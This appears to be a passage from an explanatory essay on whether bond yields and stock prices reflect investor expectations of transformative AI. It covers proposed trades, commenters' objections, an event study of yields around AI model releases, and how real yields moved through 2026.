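Chow and colleagues also suggested borrowing money and spending it now, which works whether or not rates ever rise. But as a commenter pointed out, nobody will lend a large unsecured sum for spending or donations with most of the repayment due after 15 years or more, because most people who borrowed on those terms would default. Some student loans come close, but they pay mainly for education. A secured loan such as a mortgage requires the borrower to own or buy something of similar value, which limits how much she can spend on anything else. When someone asked Yudkowsky whether effective altruists should borrow to fund AI safety, he said they should wait until AI was much more obviously close and long-term loans were available, and then borrow only if they had something useful to do with the money.

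The loan is also a gamble. If AI doesn't arrive, the borrower might be unable to pay for medical care. If it does arrive and goes well, she gains a slightly more comfortable life for a few years before universal abundance. The same asymmetry applies to shorting bonds. Another commenter argued that a dollar does more good if AI is slow to arrive, both for its owner and for charity, so people should want more money in that future and less in an AI boom. On that reasoning, even someone who expects AI soon might prefer to bet that it will arrive late.

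People who own bonds can sell them and spend the money, so they don't need a lender. The institutions that hold the most bonds have little reason to do this. Hedge funds usually hold them because they expect the price to rise soon, and pension funds hold them to pay future pensions. One commenter thought it would be close to illegal for a pension fund to ignore payments due after 2045 on the grounds that the world would probably have ended. A fund manager who sold the bonds anyway couldn't spend the proceeds on herself.

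### What the trade would earn

Chow and colleagues estimated how much a successful bet would pay using duration, which is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when interest rates rise by one point. LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term US inflation-linked bonds, had a duration of about 20 years. By this rule, a rise of 3 points, about what their model predicted from Cotra's timelines, would cut the fund's price by 60%. The rule overstates the loss from a large rise. The price of a single payment due in 20 years would fall by about 44% if its yield rose from 1.6% to 4.6%.

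A short seller also has to pay to borrow the fund's shares, which one commenter said would cost 7% a year. By a rough calculation that ignores other interest, that fee would wipe out a 60% gain in about eight and a half years and a 44% gain in a little over six.

The authors also mentioned TTT, a fund that makes a triple-sized bet against ordinary long-term Treasury bonds. They calculated that a 3-point rise in interest rates would earn its owner a "mouth-watering" 162%. How good that return is depends on how long rates take to rise.

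| Years until rates have risen by 3 points | Short bet on LTPZ: 60% minus 7 points a year | TTT: yearly return that adds up to 162% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 162% |
| 3 | 39% | 38% |
| 5 | 25% | 21% |
| 10 | −10% | 10% |

A commenter observed that 10% a year was about what ordinary share funds had returned over the previous 20 years. TTT, by contrast, had lost about 85% of its value over the previous ten. He imagined an even chance of gaining 162% and of losing 80% over the next decade. On those figures an investment of $10,000 would be worth $14,100 on average, a return of about 3.5% a year. (He got about 5%, through a slip in the arithmetic.)

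TTT might not gain 162% even if rates rise by 3 points. It resets its bet every day, so its long-run return depends on the path rates take as well as where they end up. Wei Dai, another commenter, noted that the 20-year Treasury rate rose by about one point between the start of 2019 and the start of 2023. The method used to get the 162% figure would predict a gain of 54%, but TTT lost about 20%. Someone else replied that daily resetting can also help, as in 2022, when rates rose steeply and the fund gained about 150%. TTT also bets against ordinary bonds, whose yields might not rise if AI caused deflation.

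Large investors have cheaper ways to make the bet, such as interest-rate futures, contracts whose value depends on future rates. One exchange in the thread includes an estimate of the return without heavy fees. Shorting a 30-year Treasury bond would cost 3.5% a year in interest owed, and the cash held against it might earn 2.9%. If rates rose by 2 points over 20 years, the bond's falling price would add about 2% a year, for a total return of 1.4% a year. If the same rise took only five years, the total would be 7.4% a year. A recession could push yields down by one or two points first, and the bet would then lose 20% to 40% while the investor's other assets were also falling.

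The commenter who began that exchange concluded that most people who accepted the argument should simply own fewer long-term bonds, perhaps 0–10% of their savings instead of 30%. They would pay no borrowing fee. If enough investors did this, their selling would push yields up, although each would sell only a limited amount.

Chow and colleagues estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in the US Treasury market alone. They multiplied the $17 trillion of privately held Treasury debt by its average duration of four years and a 3-percentage-point rise in rates, which gave a loss of about $2 trillion, slightly more than half of it on bonds with over ten years to run. This is what bondholders would lose if rates rose that much. An informed trader could capture only a small part of it, depending on how much she could afford to bet and how long she could wait.

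### Short horizons and the central bank

The hedge-fund trader who commented on the post thought that professionals wouldn't wait long. In his experience, bond markets don't price in events more than a year or two ahead, even known ones such as the Y2K computer problem or a contentious election in Italy or France. In the meantime, a pandemic, a major terrorist attack or a nuclear war could ruin the bet, however certain a trader was about AI. Another commenter said that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street bets the firm's money on interest rates over several years. An employee who wanted to make such bets on a large scale would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

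Distant events can affect the price of a 30-year bond even if traders have short horizons. Someone who plans to sell the bond in two years cares what the next buyer will pay, and that buyer cares what the following one will pay. But a distant event affects today's price only if each trader expects the next one to take it into account.

The trader also expected the Federal Reserve to fight a speculative rise in rates. If investors pushed up long-term rates because they foresaw a boom in ten years, loans would become more expensive now and the economy would suffer. The Fed would then cut its overnight rate and, if necessary, buy bonds. He wrote that its resources for this are "essentially unlimited", so anyone betting on higher rates would lose.

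The trader's objection is strongest in the situation Jakob described, where a few investors foresee AI and most households don't. Traders alone would then push rates up, making borrowing more expensive while households spend no more than before. In the theory of Chow and colleagues, by contrast, rates rise because people want to spend more now. That extra spending would support the economy, and a central bank that cut rates anyway would risk inflation.

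### Stocks or bonds?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the economics of advanced AI, disagreed with Jakob's claim that investors can't profit from short timelines. He agreed that interest rates were a poor indicator but thought that people who expected advanced AI soon could do better with AI stocks. People who foresaw the growth of AI had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI. Each advance raises the sales that investors expect, so shares can rise for years before transformative AI arrives. Shares can rise even if AI eventually kills or dispossesses every shareholder, as long as enough investors expect ownership to keep mattering.

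Shulman argued that money might keep its value. Governments that want AI built sooner and more safely need chips and skilled people, so they have an incentive to promise that those who provide them will keep their rewards. Jakob agreed, and said he had assumed that money would become worthless only to show that the interest-rate argument failed on its own terms.

Choosing the right shares is harder than foreseeing AI. One commenter spent an hour trying to convince a friend in private equity that OpenAI was cheap at $30 billion. The friend didn't dispute that advanced AI would arrive soon but expected competitors to take most of the profit. Others suggested buying shares in Microsoft, which was in talks to invest in OpenAI. At a $30 billion valuation, a third of OpenAI would have been worth only 0.6% of Microsoft's $1.7 trillion value. OpenAI capped its investors' profits at 100 times their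 stake, so even the maximum profit would have raised Microsoft's value by only about 60%.

If the best-informed investors buy AI stocks, share prices might seem the natural place to look for their AI timelines. In a companion post, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called the attempt "simply futile". They accepted in the discussion that stocks might still be a good way to make money from AI. Their point that growth has an unclear effect on share prices follows from a standard formula for the value of the whole stock market:

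P = D / (r − g)

P is the price, D is this year's dividends, r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of dividends, which they took to equal the growth rate of the economy. Replacing r with ρ + σg, the Ramsey rule from their original post, gives

P = D / (ρ + (σ − 1)g)

If σ is 1, growth has no effect on share prices. If σ is above 1, meaning people want more strongly to smooth their spending, faster growth lowers share prices. With σ at 2 and ρ at 1%, for example, raising growth from 2% to 10% would cut the market's value from about 33 times its dividends to about 9 times. If σ is below 1, faster growth raises share prices. Economists disagree about which case is realistic.

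The formula describes the whole market, and a successful AI company's profits could grow much faster than the economy. A LessWrong commenter therefore suggested comparing AI stocks with other stocks, since higher interest rates affect both. But he said this would be difficult because nobody knows what AI companies would be worth if investors expected no AI boom. Nvidia was then worth about $400 billion, and investors couldn't tell from its share price alone how much of that came from hopes for advanced AI.

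## Have bond investors taken AI into account?

The theory and the trade both depend on some bond investors having thought about transformative AI. Jim, who wrote the top comment under the 2023 post by Chow and colleagues, denied that any had. "Market prices aren't mystical," he wrote, "they're aggregations of traders' cognition." He argued that share prices forecast profits well because many people study companies for a living, and those who do it best get more money to trade with. He believed that nobody did similar work on AI and interest rates, and that anyone who could read trading firms' internal messages would find no estimate of the probability of transformative AI, high or low.

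Traders who have studied AI and think advanced AI is far off will hold the same bonds as traders who have never considered it, so yields will be the same in both cases but reflect a forecast only in the first. The hedge-fund trader who commented on the post supported Jim, writing that nobody in interest-rate markets talked about AI causing a massive increase in growth.

Others found such ignorance hard to believe, since the arguments were public and AI was constantly in the news. They pointed out that people at Jane Street read LessWrong, and one recalled that the firm had hosted a debate on fast takeoff between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Another commenter thought that some investors probably had a rough estimate for the next five or ten years, but that almost nobody tried to forecast anything 30 years out. In that case the 10-year yield would be better evidence than the 30-year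 yield, but it was just as low.

Another reply was that it makes no difference whether traders had rejected the idea that advanced AI was near or ignored it. If it was near, they were missing out on profits either way, and people have a strong incentive to look for important possibilities that others have overlooked. That incentive is much weaker if the bet pays as little, and as late, as its critics calculated.

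The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing a week after the post, thought Jim's comment was only slightly too strong. He wrote that some traders, including himself, had shifted their portfolios to gain from higher rates. In 2021 he had taken out a 30-year mortgage at a fixed 2.5%, mainly because it was a good deal regardless of AI, but the prospect of AI made him more eager to borrow, and to borrow more. He thought such trades had barely affected prices, because the few people who took the argument seriously had better bets available. He expected markets to react slowly at every step, and said it would be a huge surprise if prices fully reflected AI by the end of 2023 or even 2024. This prediction is hard to test, because it depends on how large the effects of AI turn out to be.

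### Can a minority move the price?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that low rates should not change the mind of anyone who already knew that few rich and influential people expected advanced AI soon. In his view, the rates only reflect what a survey of those people would show.

One of the authors strongly disagreed, replying that markets are efficient because the best-informed people have the most to gain from trading, so a price can be right even when most investors are wrong. Shah then asked him to describe a world in which prices predicted advanced AI within 30 years even though nearly all bankers, hedge-fund managers and billionaires dismissed the idea. Shah thought these sceptics would take the other side of every trade and push prices back, since they had more money.

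Carl Shulman thought that investors with less than $1 trillion between them chose their investments on the belief that such AI would arrive by the 2030s. Even $1 trillion could buy only a small fraction of the semiconductor, cloud and AI companies at current prices, and a larger group of investors would gladly sell to them if prices rose much. He added that financial analysts almost never estimated the probability of advanced AI or the profits it would bring.

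In the simplest model of a betting market, a small group of investors might have little effect on the price. If everyone has logarithmic utility, the price of a bet equals the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Jakob had put the world's assets at $500 trillion or more, so investors with $1 trillion would hold at most 0.2%. If those investors were certain of AI within 30 years and everyone else thought it impossible, the price would imply at most a 0.2% chance.

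Chow and colleagues objected that Shulman's reasoning would mean prices could never change. They noted that prices can move without much trading. If a company announces a disaster, for example, its shares can open 30% lower before anyone has sold, because nobody will pay the old price. But this happens when investors agree about what the news means, and Shah and Shulman were describing a market where investors disagree.

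Shulman gave the example of the 2020 US election, after which he and many others made money by betting that Donald Trump would not overturn the result. Informed bettors had a strong incentive to bet, but partisans with more money kept the odds wrong for some time. Chow and colleagues answered that government bond markets are much larger than political betting sites, some of which cap each person's stake at a few hundred dollars. Shulman replied that the odds were also wrong on cryptocurrency betting markets without caps. A larger market attracts more professionals, but the informed minority also needs more money to move it.

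Yudkowsky cited the 2008 financial crisis. Some traders foresaw it and made fortunes, but they could not move enough money to shift the wider market before it came. Their profits eventually gave them more to invest, which is how informed traders are supposed to gain influence over prices.

That process had begun for AI investors by September 2025, when Halperin discussed it on the Future of Life Institute podcast. He said very few people in finance had been thinking about AI timelines two or three years earlier, but more were now. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose arguments with Halperin had inspired the original post, had since started a hedge fund that reportedly had $1.5 billion in assets and a 47% return. Aschenbrenner expected interest rates to rise as bond traders began to take AI into account. His fund was tiny compared with the $17 trillion of privately held Treasury debt that Chow and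 colleagues had counted in 2023.

### Investors who had heard of AI

Chow and colleagues also named investors who already took advanced AI seriously. Cathie Wood, an asset manager, expected it within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047.

These examples refute the claim that no investor had considered the idea, but Wood and Son were known for buying technology companies, and neither example was a bet against bonds. The post did name one person who had made that bet, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had written publicly that he was betting, or had bet, against 30-year government bonds.

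The jump in lithium shares after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954 is better evidence that a few people can move a price. The public didn't know that the bomb contained lithium, so most investors can't have known either. But moving the shares of a few lithium producers takes far less money than moving the Treasury market. Whoever bought the shares could also expect a profit soon.

### Were markets slow to notice Covid?

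Several commenters thought markets had failed to anticipate Covid-19, which should have been easier to foresee than advanced AI. Experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, and people could count the cases daily, yet US shares did not crash until 20 February 2020. A post on the EA Forum had raised the alarm on 26 January. On 6 February, one commenter, who had written about the virus for the news site Vox, was discussing with housemates what they would need if they couldn't go out for weeks. Wei Dai reported huge profits from options that pay when share prices fall.

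Defenders of the market replied that the Dow Jones index had stopped rising in early January and crashed about three weeks before the general public recognised the threat. One of them had at first thought investors were slow to react, but changed his mind when he found a timeline of cases. It showed that on 21 February, for the first time, at least three countries besides China reported ten or more new cases in a day. He concluded that investors had been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading internationally.

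Another defender had taken part in a forecasting tournament among rationalists in mid-January 2020. Only one participant thought the virus more likely than not to kill 10,000 people. The famous early warnings on Twitter dated from 16 and 17 February, only days before the crash. Someone else noted that an investor who bought American shares on 20 February 2020 was up 20% by the time of the discussion, so the shares had not obviously been too expensive.

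The two sides were arguing about a delay of less than four weeks in investors' response to Covid. If bond prices did not reflect AI, investors would have been overlooking it for years, which is a much larger failure. But Covid forced investors to pay attention within weeks, and nothing comparable forces them to form a view on AI in the 2040s.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone can predict how interest rates will react to a strange event, and he used Covid as an example. People who saw the pandemic coming could reasonably bet that share prices would swing more widely. But he didn't think anyone had predicted the whole sequence of a crash, an even steeper recovery after the Federal Reserve stepped in, and high inflation later.

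### Cowen's appeal to the market

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel at the Progress Conference in 2024, Tyler Cowen used market prices as evidence against explosive growth. He said that real interest rates and share prices looked "startlingly normal", and that the economists who study growth agreed with the markets. He expected AI to add about half a percentage point a year to growth. He estimated that government, healthcare, education and nonprofits make up roughly half of the US economy, and thought they might take 30 years to use AI well.

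Cowen also said that most economists and social scientists were "blind and asleep" to the promise of strong AI, and that he trusted AI experts on that subject. This weakens his appeal to the market. If economists have overlooked what AI can do, bond investors who rely on their forecasts may have too, so the agreement between the two groups is weak evidence that either is right.

Normal-looking interest rates also can't confirm Cowen's own forecast of half a point of extra growth. Based on the average relationship Chow and colleagues found in their survey data, that growth would raise real rates by only about a quarter of a point, too little to distinguish from their ordinary movements.

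### How bonds react to new AI models

A direct way to check whether bond investors are paying attention to AI is to see how they react to AI news. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They measured how yields on ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after, then did the same with 30 days on each side.

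Bond yields fell around AI model releases, whereas Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that they rise if a release makes transformative AI seem closer. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders do see models early. For example, the testing organisation METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public.

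Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to find out which releases were good news. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the first group.

They used two tests to check whether chance could explain the results. The first compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. The second kept the real dates but shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The table gives the probability that, if AI releases had no effect, changes would be at least as large as those observed, after a correction for the number of different bonds tested.

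| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted data, 15 days | Shifted data, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 with faster progress | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with slower progress | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers usually want a figure below 5%, so the evidence is fairly strong for the good-news releases over the shorter period and weak for all releases over the longer one. Removing any one release from the sample made little difference, but removing certain combinations of two or three made the result statistically insignificant.

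There are other reasons for caution. More than half the releases came in 2025, so a typical trading day that year fell inside three or four of the longer periods. The regression allows for this overlap by adding the releases' effects together, but it can't fully separate them. Nvidia's share price also showed little reaction to the releases, and it would be odd for news about AI to move government bonds more reliably than the shares of the leading AI chipmaker.

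The size of the effect is also surprising. In a simple model that Andrews and Farboodi fitted to inflation-linked bonds, each release lowered long-term real rates by about 0.1 percentage points. If those effects were permanent, 30 releases would have lowered rates by about 3 points, yet long-term real yields rose by about 1 point over the same three years. Either something else pushed rates up by about 4 points, or the effect of each release soon faded.

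Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but it is less clear what investors expect from it. In the simple model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes include human extinction and an economy so rich that money no longer matters. A smaller chance of these outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Either one would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so the relative price of the two should have stayed the same, but ordinary long-term bonds gained value compared with inflation-linked ones.

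Precautionary saving could explain why good news about AI lowers yields, but Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of greater uncertainty about growth. Such uncertainty compounds over time, so it should lower rates more for distant years than for near ones, but rates fell by almost the same amount across the range they examined, 10 to 20 years ahead. However, their model assumes that people can insure themselves against personal misfortune, so it would not capture workers' fear that AI will take their own jobs while the economy booms.

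Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations in which growth expectations rise and yields still fall. The economist Ricardo Caballero has suggested that AI may enrich wealthy households that save much of what they gain. Faster growth may also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, though the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear reaction. Andrews and Farboodi also report that Daniel Björkegren, extending an earlier version of their work, found that yields rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A fall in yields therefore can't show whether investors expect a boom, a slump or a boom that doesn't benefit them.

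### Yields since 2022

Long-term real yields have risen a good deal since Chow and colleagues wrote their post. The US 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It was 2.61% on 17 December 2025, according to Federal Reserve data on YCharts' *30 Year Treasury Inflation-Indexed Security Rate*. On 20 August 2026 the Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The 10-year real yield was also 1.6% at the end of 2022. It had reached 2.95% by early December 2026, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026).

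Anyone who had bet on higher rates would have been right about the direction. A rise of 1.4 percentage points would cut the price of the LTPZ fund by about 27% under the duration rule that Chow and colleagues used, or about 24% under a more exact calculation. A small investor who paid the 7% yearly borrowing fee quoted in the discussion would have lost about 25 percentage points to fees by August 2026 and roughly broken even. A large investor with cheaper access to the market could have kept much more of the gain.

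Timing made a big difference. The Treasury first sold the same 30-year bond in February 2026 at a real yield of 2.473%. By August its price before inflation adjustment had fallen about a tenth, to 88.3. Someone who shorted it in February would have made roughly 6% in six months after covering the inflation adjustment and one interest payment, but before fees and any interest on cash.

Most accounts of the rise do not mention expectations of transformative AI. Halperin said in September 2025 that the increase since the pandemic was "probably not because of AI" and attributed it to central banks' fight against inflation. TipsWatch attributed the 2026 increase to the inflation shock from the war in Iran and to heavy borrowing by government and companies. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* reported that investors feared inflation might force the Federal Reserve to raise rates.

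The economist Menzie Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase in 10-year yields between late February and late September was in real yields, so the rise can't be explained just by lenders demanding compensation for higher prices. But inflation can still raise real yields if investors expect the Federal Reserve to fight it with higher interest rates. Borrowing for data centers also contributed to the rise.

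### AI on the central bank's agenda

By 2026 central bankers were discussing AI and interest rates in public. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, expects spending on AI to raise measured prices over the next year and AI to hold prices down in the long term, according to Blockworks' investor newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher*. DoubleLine's *the parallel rise in real and nominal yields* quotes him drawing attention to the rise in real yields at his July press conference. In May, Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed had warned that AI could cause stagflation, a mix of high inflation and weak growth.

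The same newsletter described both of Maresca's models, including the earlier one's prediction that one-year interest rates could reach 10–16% before transformative AI arrives. It also reprinted a chart by Dallas Fed researchers showing income per person soaring in one future and falling to zero in another, where humanity dies out.

Jim's description of traders who have never heard of the idea is therefore much less plausible in 2026 than it was in January 2023. But most of this discussion concerns inflation, jobs and spending on data centers over the next few years, and an investor can follow all of it without estimating the chance of 30% growth. Halperin said in 2025 that some forecasters in finance had become much more optimistic, but the average ten-year growth forecast across investment banks and consultancies had hardly changed.
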